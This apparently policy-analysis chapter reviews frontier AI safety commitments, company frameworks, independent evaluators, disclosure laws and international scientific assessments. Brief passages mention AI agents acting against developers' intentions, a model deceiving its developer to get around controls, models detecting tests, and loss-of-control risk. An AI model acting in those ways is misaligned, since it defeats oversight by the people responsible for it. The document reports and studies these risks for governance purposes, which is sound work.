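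The signatories came from more countries than the developers at the Bletchley testing session had. They included Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the last additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

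The commitments are more specific than the Bletchley statement, but they leave the most important decisions to the companies. Each company sets its own thresholds. It may withhold information if publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company judges what is disproportionate. It must explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its risks, so it could comply by stating that none of them do.

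The commitments say companies should share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, where appropriate. A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For most leading developers that country is the United States, so the commitments give Kenya or Brazil no particular claim to information about models that people there use every day. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) discusses what companies should disclose while a model is still in development, which the commitments leave open.

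### Compliance by the deadline and since

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checked the sixteen original signatories when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025. Ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B- (The Midas Project, 2025). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunication agency, lists six companies that complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short (ITU, 2025). These figures come from the same tracker, so they do not independently confirm the Midas Project's findings.

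Some companies published their frameworks late, and NVIDIA, one of the four companies that joined later, published its framework after the others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that twelve companies had a framework by December 2025. The following summary of the 20 signatories draws on that paper and on the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Published document | Signatories |
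|---|---|
| Framework for frontier AI risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| None | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten of the twelve frameworks come from original signatories. This is more than the six that fully complied by the deadline, partly because METR counts any framework that exists, whereas the Midas Project also judged the contents. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic AI risks, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. It reported that Anthropic and Meta had each put most of their framework into practice, though at least for Anthropic this is based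 on the company's own answer to a survey.

### What the frameworks contain

Readers can use the frameworks to compare which risks companies worry about. According to METR's comparison, eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons, and most also cover cyberattacks. At the end of 2025, only Naver and xAI listed loss of control as a category, and Google DeepMind listed misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Several others covered related dangers, such as AI that speeds up AI research. Only Cohere and NVIDIA included unlawful discrimination.

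Companies have disclosed more, but their disclosures are much less helpful for comparing how dangerous the models are, because governments still lack agreement on terms and companies use different thresholds for the same risk. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers how much additional harm its models would cause compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft can rate a model's risk "high" if it helps a moderately skilled person make a known weapon, or an expert make a new one. If two companies report that their models are below their thresholds, a minister cannot conclude that the models are equally safe.

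In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI examined how far the frameworks bind the companies. They assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so a large part of the shortfall cannot be explained by the difficulty of the subject.

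Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious finding is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Measures against loss of control are particularly weak, with most companies describing research they hope to do. Outsiders reading such a framework can hardly predict what the company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

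Companies also revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, the last five starting with version 3.0 in February 2026. Revisions make sense because models change quickly, and the Seoul text allows them if the company explains its reasons. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification.

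The most important change is to companies' promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these promises. Some had made the decision depend on what competitors do. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI supported the option of a pause, but only if other well-resourced companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

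The Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks exceed the thresholds makes no exception for competition, though a company can reasonably argue that stopping alone would leave the field to a less careful rival. Stelling and colleagues also point out that if companies measure their risks against one another's, they may lower their standards together.

### Assessors inside the companies

Assessors who sign confidentiality terms can examine material that companies will not publish. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions, except where the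 report noted otherwise. Such statements are valuable because readers who cannot see the redacted material can still learn whether it matters.

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. Its reviewers read a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect the changes anticipated in the updated review.

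Both exercises were temporary. In October 2026 Anthropic went further, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR employees work laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

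The agreement followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to a source, Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The day before the announcement, METR proposed its own conditions, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any limits on access.

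Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is the only organisation at the highest of the three levels Anthropic is setting up. SecureBio, which was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, is at the lowest level and needs the company's approval to publish. Governments would particularly want an independent opinion on the risks from these weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

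UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks. The comparison holds for day-to-day access, but a bank does not choose its inspectors, and they work for an authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour, which METR cannot do. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions concern among researchers and evaluators that the leading companies could influence independent reviews too much by controlling access and publication.

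OpenAI took a similar step in November 2026. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. With four assessors, what one organisation misses matters less. But METR now has a role at both companies, so governments that rely on these reviews depend heavily on one non-profit.

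UA.News reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI have also signed an agreement with the White House on independent evaluations. Mistral and the Chinese developers are not among them.

### Disclosure laws

Several participants at Bletchley thought that governments would eventually have to put voluntary commitments into law. California did so for part of the Seoul agreement with Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Breaking its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The rule may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a statement that a company "may consider" something is hard to violate.

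California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

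These duties fill a gap. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies for its 2026 index about their policies on reporting serious incidents to governments, OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The association announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but did not reveal which companies had shared what.

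The definition of an incident is narrow, however. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, the theft of a model or a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A worrying result in a company's laboratory would usually not qualify, although a government would need this information to act before anyone is hurt.

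Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Outside reviews by METR or SecureBio are still voluntary for companies.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice and giving a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral has signed, so the office should receive its framework, which the public may never see. Meta declined to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

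### Do companies shape the account of risk?

Companies influence almost every stage of this process. They decide which risks to include in a framework, where to set the thresholds and, in most cases, who may check the results. They also review drafts of the International AI Safety Report. The Frontier Model Forum defends the frameworks' narrow scope by arguing that some extreme risks need separate treatment because conventional risk management may not be adequate for them. The argument is plausible, but the narrow scope also keeps discrimination and job losses out of the documents that governments read most closely.

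The companies' focus came partly from the summits. The Seoul text specified frameworks on "severe risks", and the UK had already concentrated the Bletchley summit on misuse and loss of control. The signatories also agreed in Seoul to give priority to research on societal risks, but they did not have to publish anything on it by a deadline.

AI companies sometimes publish unflattering findings about their own models. OpenAI, for example, reported that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A company that wanted only to reassure people would not have published this. But warning about a model's dangerous abilities also advertises how capable it is, so a company that discloses them may not be as open about less impressive failures.

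Independent grades are a partial check on the companies' own accounts.

| Assessment | What it graded | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Six policies from October 2023, against the UK's list | Anthropic, 82% | Meta, 48% |
| The Midas Project | Sixteen signatories in February 2025, against the Seoul commitments | Anthropic, B- | Six companies, F |
| Stelling and colleagues | Twelve frameworks in 2025, against practice in other industries | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
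| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' wider safety practices in 2026 | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

Anthropic came first every time, but its result ranges from good to poor depending on the standard, so a company and its critics can accurately quote very different grades. All four assessments rely heavily on published documents, which favours companies that write a lot about safety. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers include prominent researchers who are deeply worried about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls and whose work anyone can examine.

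There is fairly good evidence that the summits made companies publish more. Seven policies appeared together just before Bletchley, when only Anthropic had a capability scaling policy. By the end of 2025 there were twelve frameworks. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, seven had signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those had published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two that had not signed, had not published one either.

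This comparison is too small to prove that signing made the difference. Companies already willing to publish may have been more likely to sign, and both non-signatories are Chinese companies that work under different rules and pressures. Anthropic published its first policy before either summit. The Future of Life Institute also links the latest updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so the summits explain only part of those updates.

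Summit deadlines worked best for documents that a company could write without revealing much about a particular model. Outsiders gained access to test results and internal models mainly through separate negotiations, often years later. A future host could ask each company for its latest results on one agreed risk, which would be more useful than another framework. Companies would state whom the model helped, which tools it was compared with, and who outside the company had checked the result. The host could publish the answers side by side and list the companies that had not replied.

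## Writing a scientific assessment that every group can use

Companies use different thresholds and comparisons when they report on their models, and few ministers could interpret the results without help. Someone has to compare those results with the academic research and explain what scientists know, what they dispute and what nobody has measured. The UK government did this itself at first, then asked an international group of researchers to take over.

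### From a British paper to an international commission

The UK government published its discussion paper on frontier AI on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. It had asked eight outside experts to comment on the paper, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist; Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI; and Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight represented another government. Officials described the paper as the start of a conversation and acknowledged that it left out many risks.

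The paper gave participants common background reading, but it was a weaker basis for agreement because any delegation could dismiss a passage it disliked as one country's opinion.

On the second day of the summit, the countries present agreed to support an international "State of the Science" report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Researchers would summarise existing work instead of producing their own, identify research priorities and make no policy recommendations, and they would finish before the next summit. The UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair the work and provided the secretariat. Countries would nominate members of an advisory panel.

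Governments that disagree about regulation can still use the report because it makes no recommendations. British and Chinese officials can read the same account of what models can do and draw different conclusions. But the report can't be fully neutral, since choosing which risks to cover influences which ones ministers think about.

Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

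### Who wrote and reviewed the 2026 edition

The rules for the first report are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for the second edition. Together, the two documents give this sequence:

1. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers.
2. The writers draft their sections, and outside specialists comment on early versions.
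3. The advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations review a combined draft.
4. The writers consider the comments and use those they find appropriate.
5. The chair settles any remaining disputes and takes responsibility for the final text.

The 2026 edition names 33 writers. Most work at universities, research institutes, think tanks or non-profits, and none is listed with a company that develops frontier models. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, is listed with an organisation based in the Global Majority. The 24 senior advisers have a wider range of opinions and backgrounds. They include Narayanan as well as Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

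Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the advisory panel, according to Bengio and colleagues. On the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, more than half of the 31 people named were officials or advisers in governments or international organisations. Kenya nominated an official from its technology ministry, Brazil a professor and Japan the chief technology officer of Sony. Panel members are supposed to promote the report in their own countries. An official may know less than a professor about how developers train models, but probably has a better chance of getting the findings into a minister's briefing.

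Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and smaller firms such as Qhala in Kenya and Digital Umuganda in Rwanda. Amazon, Mistral and xAI took part in the testing session at Bletchley but are not listed as reviewers. No Chinese developer is listed either, although the report's examples of general-purpose AI include Chinese models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

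Another 30 organisations reviewed the draft as civil society. They are more international than the civil society guests at Bletchley, and include the African Centre for Technology Studies and India's Digital Futures Lab. As at Bletchley, none is a trade union or consumer organisation. Five of the 30 also had staff among the writers: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. They were therefore poorly placed to give an independent opinion on the draft.

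The reviewers do not all have the same rights. Under the 2024 rules, the chair first tries to reach consensus within the advisory panel. A panel member who still disagrees with the near-final text can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The UK still offered this option in July 2025, while the second edition was being prepared, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The rules give companies and civil society no such right, so if the writers reject a comment from the Ada Lovelace Institute or OpenAI, readers may never learn of it.

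### Who has the last word

Sunak wanted a panel like the IPCC, which reviews climate research. The UK government later described the rules for the AI report as "inspired by best practice" in initiatives such as the IPCC. But the two processes differ greatly in who approves the text.

The IPCC's authors spend several years writing an assessment. Government delegates then meet to approve its summary for policymakers line by line. They decide by consensus, so a single country can delay agreement on a sentence. The authors attend the meeting and can refuse wording that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments also accept the full report, but they do not edit its chapters line by line.

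Line-by-line approval gives governments a sense of ownership. A country that has approved a sentence about sea levels cannot easily dispute it in the next climate negotiation. But approval takes time, and governments can remove inconvenient material. In 2014, for example, they cut several figures from a summary on reducing emissions. These figures grouped countries' emissions by income, and they remained in the full report, which far fewer politicians read.

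For the AI report, the writers and chair had "full discretion" over the content, according to Bengio and colleagues. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback. A government that dislikes a finding can argue against it and ask for a footnote, but cannot delete it. This arrangement also saves time, so the writers could use evidence published up to December 2025 in a report that came out in February 2026.

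However, the number of countries on the panel is a poor guide to how many governments accept the findings. A government can nominate an expert without endorsing the result, and according to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Scientists may come to agree on the evidence through this process, but ministers still have to decide whether they agree too.

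The writers' discretion also depends on arrangements made by one government, the UK's. It chose the chair, its AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition, and the Crown owns the copyright. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to appoint and coordinates edits after the panel's comments. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until a suitable long-term international home was agreed.

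Bengio's own opinions could also cause distrust. He has the final say on the wording and has publicly warned that AI could pose an existential threat. Sceptics can reasonably ask whether he gives their arguments enough weight. One way to check is to see how the report handles a subject on which experts disagree.

### How the report records a disagreement

In the section on jobs, for example, Bengio and colleagues write that economists "disagree on the magnitude of future impacts". Some expect new jobs to make up for those that AI replaces, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

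The writers explain that much of the disagreement is about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear.

They also present evidence that does not clearly favour either side. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Others found that employment had fallen since late 2022 for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but had stayed stable or grown for older workers in the same occupations. On one online platform, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release.

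Both groups of economists can accept all of these results. A finance ministry that plans for modest change can see which assumption it is making. A trade union can cite the figures for young workers without claiming they prove that mass unemployment is coming. The writers also note that most studies estimate how exposed an occupation is to AI because there is little data on how much people in each occupation actually use it, particularly outside the United States.

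The passage is less helpful for judging how many economists hold each view. It gives no estimates, so a reader could mistake a small minority for half the profession. A survey could provide them, although the most popular view might still be wrong.

### What the narrower scope left out

The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, this scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. These subjects had been fairly prominent. Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* described the 2025 edition by listing environmental impact, copyright infringement and loss of privacy alongside biological and chemical attacks.

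Bengio attributes the change to extensive consultation. The writers say they made it because they think rigorous analysis is most valuable where scientific understanding is weakest, and because they wanted to complement the UN's new scientific panel. The change also brought the report closer to its original commission, which was about frontier AI.

The 2026 edition still covers some societal risks, including job losses, AI-generated sexual images and people's reliance on AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional conversation. But even its supporters seem to have been unsure what the new scope included. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that the edition reviewed the concentration of power, although it has no section on that topic.

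The first reason for narrowing the scope means that the more thoroughly researchers document a harm, the weaker the case for including it in the report. This makes sense if the purpose is to reduce uncertainty, but ministers who treat the report as a guide to what matters may assume that an omitted harm is less serious. Old findings may also not apply to new models. In its 2023 paper, the UK government warned that frontier models' lack of transparency made it very hard to establish how bias had entered their decisions.

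For each risk in the report, the writers set out recent findings, gaps in the evidence, possible safeguards and difficult choices for policymakers. They no longer do this for bias, privacy and environmental harms, and experts from 29 countries no longer review those topics. A minister preparing for the New Delhi summit could read several pages on AI companions but would find no section on biased lending decisions. The signatories of the open letter to Sunak had asked governments to deal with this kind of harm.

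The timing made the loss worse, because the narrower edition came out in the same month that the UN appointed its panel, which did not report until July. In the meantime, the most recent edition to cover these subjects was more than a year old. The UN panel has since taken up some of these subjects. Its seven subject areas include the environment, human rights and democracy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

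### The United States withholds its support

The United States did not back the 2026 edition, and the final report does not list it among the nominating countries. The US Commerce Department had appeared in the 2025 report, and one of its lawyers was still listed on the advisory panel in July 2025. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

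The department did not respond when a journalist asked why. Officials may have objected to the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international agreements. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

The decision probably had little effect on the text. The report did not need every government's approval, so the United States could withhold its name but could not block the report or demand changes in return for its support. Researchers at American universities were among the main writers, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft.

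The report's influence may have suffered more. No American nominee has the job of promoting the findings in Washington, and the US government has more power over frontier developers than any other government. Almost two-thirds of the notable AI models developed in 2024 came from the United States, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite. American officials may agree with much of the report, but other governments can't point to American support in a negotiation.

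### Three other assessments

The General Assembly created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, in the same resolution as the Global Dialogue. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied through an open call, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of the applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may have the same nationality. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The panel's findings do not need approval from governments or UN officials.

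The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. A comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reported that Ressa told journalists the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This rule makes the findings harder to dismiss. But if the panel applies it strictly, it may leave out a serious danger because experts disagree about it, whereas the safety report can describe the disagreement.

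Some members of the UN panel work for AI companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists the head of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya and a research leader at Google DeepMind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended separate advisory councils for industry and civil society, and a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group. These councils would have given both groups a formal channel for their views. Instead, the panel may consult outside experts informally.

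Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, but doubts about the panel's independence remain. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report left unresolved how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. Publishing every member's disclosures would let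 outsiders judge such ties.

Companies had a larger role in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Singapore's government organised a scientific meeting in May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July. The more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, so Chinese and American developers worked on the same text. The head of the Frontier Model Forum sat on the 14-member steering committee with researchers from several Chinese institutions. Singapore's technology and media regulator ran the secretariat with two non-government organisations, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute.

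The contributors agreed on priorities for research, which is easier than agreeing on how large a risk is. Two scientists who disagree about loss of control may both want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. A companion report lists ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Developers supplied much of the information about current practice.

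The World Internet Conference published its own assessment in November 2026. Yi Zeng, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, whose group had graded companies' policies in 2023. All 11 members of the writing group work at institutions in China. Dozens of other organisations provided material or comments, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as SaferAI from France and Smart Africa, but none of the leading American developers did.

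The writing group used safety tests, records of AI incidents and expert opinion to assess five areas of risk. It ranked misuse and crime, the integrity of information, and failures in critical systems as currently the most pressing. It also used 22 indicators to score how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, and proposed ways for governments and companies to coordinate. The ranking and proposals give officials more direct guidance than the safety report does, but governments with other priorities may find them harder to accept.

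| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN preliminary report | Singapore Consensus 2026 | World Internet Conference report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Main authors | 33 writers under a chair whom the UK chose | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed | Three lead writers and a steering committee | 11 writers at Chinese institutions |
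| Companies' part | 18 reviewed a draft | Some members work for companies | Staff of American and Chinese developers contributed | Mainly Chinese companies contributed |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Priorities for safety research, and AI agents | Five areas of risk and countries' readiness |
| Policy advice | None | None | Research priorities only | Proposals for coordination |

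The same people worked on several of these assessments. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Yi Zeng was China's nominee to the safety report's advisory panel. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter of the safety report and contributed to the Singapore and World Internet Conference reports. This overlap helps the groups learn from each other, but it means a minister should not treat four similar conclusions as four independent findings.

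### Independence or ownership, speed or breadth

Governments are more likely to act on findings they have approved, but approval gives them power over the text. The case for denying them that power is stronger in AI than in climate science, because the evidence changes faster and several of the governments that would approve the text see AI as strategic competition. The American decision showed that an independent report can continue without its most important potential supporter. It also showed that when a report doesn't require formal approval, a government can leave without explaining which findings it rejects.

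A summit host could give governments more ownership of the report without letting them edit it. After publication, each government could state in writing which main findings it accepts, which it disputes and on what evidence. The host could publish the replies together so readers could see where governments agree on the evidence. Some governments would not answer or would send only a short, polite reply, but readers would still learn more from that than from a list of nominees.

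Companies and civil society need a different safeguard, because they can't approve the text or add a footnote. The IPCC publishes its expert reviewers' comments with the authors' responses. If Bengio's team did the same, outsiders could check whether companies had persuaded the writers to soften a finding, and whether the writers had taken civil society's objections seriously. Some companies might be less candid if their comments were published, so the team would need a way to protect confidential details.

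Speed is important because assessments quickly become dated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. By July, the UN panel put the figure at over a billion. The Singapore contributors reported that month that new models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The safety report's team published two shorter updates between its first and second full editions, and such updates are probably a better way to follow these changes than waiting for the next full edition.

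Broad assessments take longer because they need more kinds of expertise and more people have to agree. The UN panel covered seven subject areas within four months of its first meeting, but called the result preliminary. Short updates suit the capabilities of new models, which can change within weeks. Discrimination, job losses and environmental damage often become visible only after months of data collection, so a slower report on them does less harm. The bodies involved would have to agree publicly on who covers what, or bias could again go without a current assessment.

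Countries with few AI specialists would gain the most from such an agreement. The UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Their officials cannot easily repeat the tests or judge which of several reports to believe. A fifth report would help them less than a short joint guide to where the assessments agree, where they differ and which evidence explains the difference.

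## Running the talks between the groups

A scientific assessment gives delegates the same evidence, but they have to meet to learn how others interpret it and to question the companies that supplied some of it. At Bletchley, the UK held mixed discussions for everyone on the first day and smaller meetings of leaders, ministers, companies and a few others on the second.

### The first day at Bletchley

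Delegates had to go through security between 7 and 8 on the morning of 1 November 2023, but the programme didn't start until 10:30. Ministers, executives, researchers and campaigners therefore spent over two hours drinking coffee together. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired one of the roundtables later that day. She says in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* that the mingling may have been part of the summit's success.

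Governments used the speeches in the opening session partly to make announcements. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said that the United States would set up its own AI safety institute, just after the UK had announced one. Most of the discussion took place afterwards, in two sets of four roundtables.

Each roundtable had 35 delegates, according to *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit* (Margetts, 2023). Four roundtables of that size would hold 140 people, nearly everyone at the summit, so the four in each set probably met at the same time. If so, each delegate could join only two of the eight.

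| Roundtable | Chair |
|---|---|
| 1. Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian innovation minister |
| 2. Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 3. Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean communications minister |
| 4. Integration of frontier AI into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University |
| 5. What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, British technology secretary |
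| 6. What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| 7. What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| 8. What scientists should do | Angela McLean, British government chief scientific adviser |

Four chairs came from governments and four from universities, research institutes, think tanks or non-profits. None came from a company, so no developer led a discussion of its own conduct. The second group still had some ties to government and industry, because the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution and the Partnership on AI has large technology companies among its members.

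The UK kept journalists out of the roundtables. The chairs reported back in a livestream at the end of the day, and the UK published the main points from all eight discussions.

### What the risk roundtables concluded

The UK government reported that participants in the misuse roundtable thought companies' safeguards were a start but that governments had to act too. They wanted governments, industry and experts to work together, especially on testing. Misuse was probably the easiest subject to agree on. CSIS noted that every country at Bletchley belonged to the treaty banning biological weapons, and that the cybersecurity discussion seemed to cover only non-state attackers. Governments could therefore condemn AI-assisted hacking without discussing their own.

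Participants in the second roundtable expected AI to keep surprising its developers, partly because models can connect to other systems in too many combinations for anyone to foresee every result before release. They also thought that the same properties that make advanced AI useful in medicine or science make it dangerous, so the potential benefits did not justify rushing safety tests. They worried about open models because nobody can withdraw one after its release, but they recognised that such models help research and wanted more discussion of how to balance the risks and benefits.

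Participants in the third roundtable, on loss of control, considered restrictions on AI development. Those in the fourth, on society, focused more on existing tools. They wanted governments to clarify how current rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and to use public procurement to set an example. They also wanted a wide range of citizens, including young people, to help decide how AI is used, for instance by sitting on government advisory boards.

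Participants at all four tables wanted better testing, but they had different tests in mind. Those at the second and third tables asked for rigorous tests in secure conditions, which suit a search for dangerous capabilities. Those at the fourth asked for continuous evaluation that measures effects on society and accounts for where people use a model. A model could, for example, pass the first kind of test by refusing to help with a pathogen, but fail the second by giving less ambitious career advice to someone who sounds working class. An agreement to "test frontier AI" would not settle which of these tests a government should pay for first.

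### Loss of control and the word "existential"

The loss-of-control roundtable shows how delegates with very different views could accept the same conclusions. The conclusions began with the reassurance that the models of 2023 were relatively easy to control, because they needed a person to prompt them, generally failed at planning towards a goal over time, and could take few actions in the real world. Participants expected all of this to change. Models have since become much better at planning and acting on their own, so the reassurance applies only to the models of 2023.

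From there the published conclusions run as follows:

1. Current models present no existential risk.
2. It is unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that would substantially evade human control.
3. There is too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it is misaligned, misused or badly controlled.
4. It "may be suitable" to act soon, with tighter restrictions or "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of development.
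5. Such measures would work only if governments could stop bad actors from getting around them.

Sceptics can accept the third point because it gives no probability and many unlikely things are hard to rule out, while people who fear human extinction can accept it as a reason for urgent action. To agree on a pause, delegates would also have had to judge how likely the danger was and how much economic and scientific benefit to give up to avoid it, and the UK recorded no such judgement.

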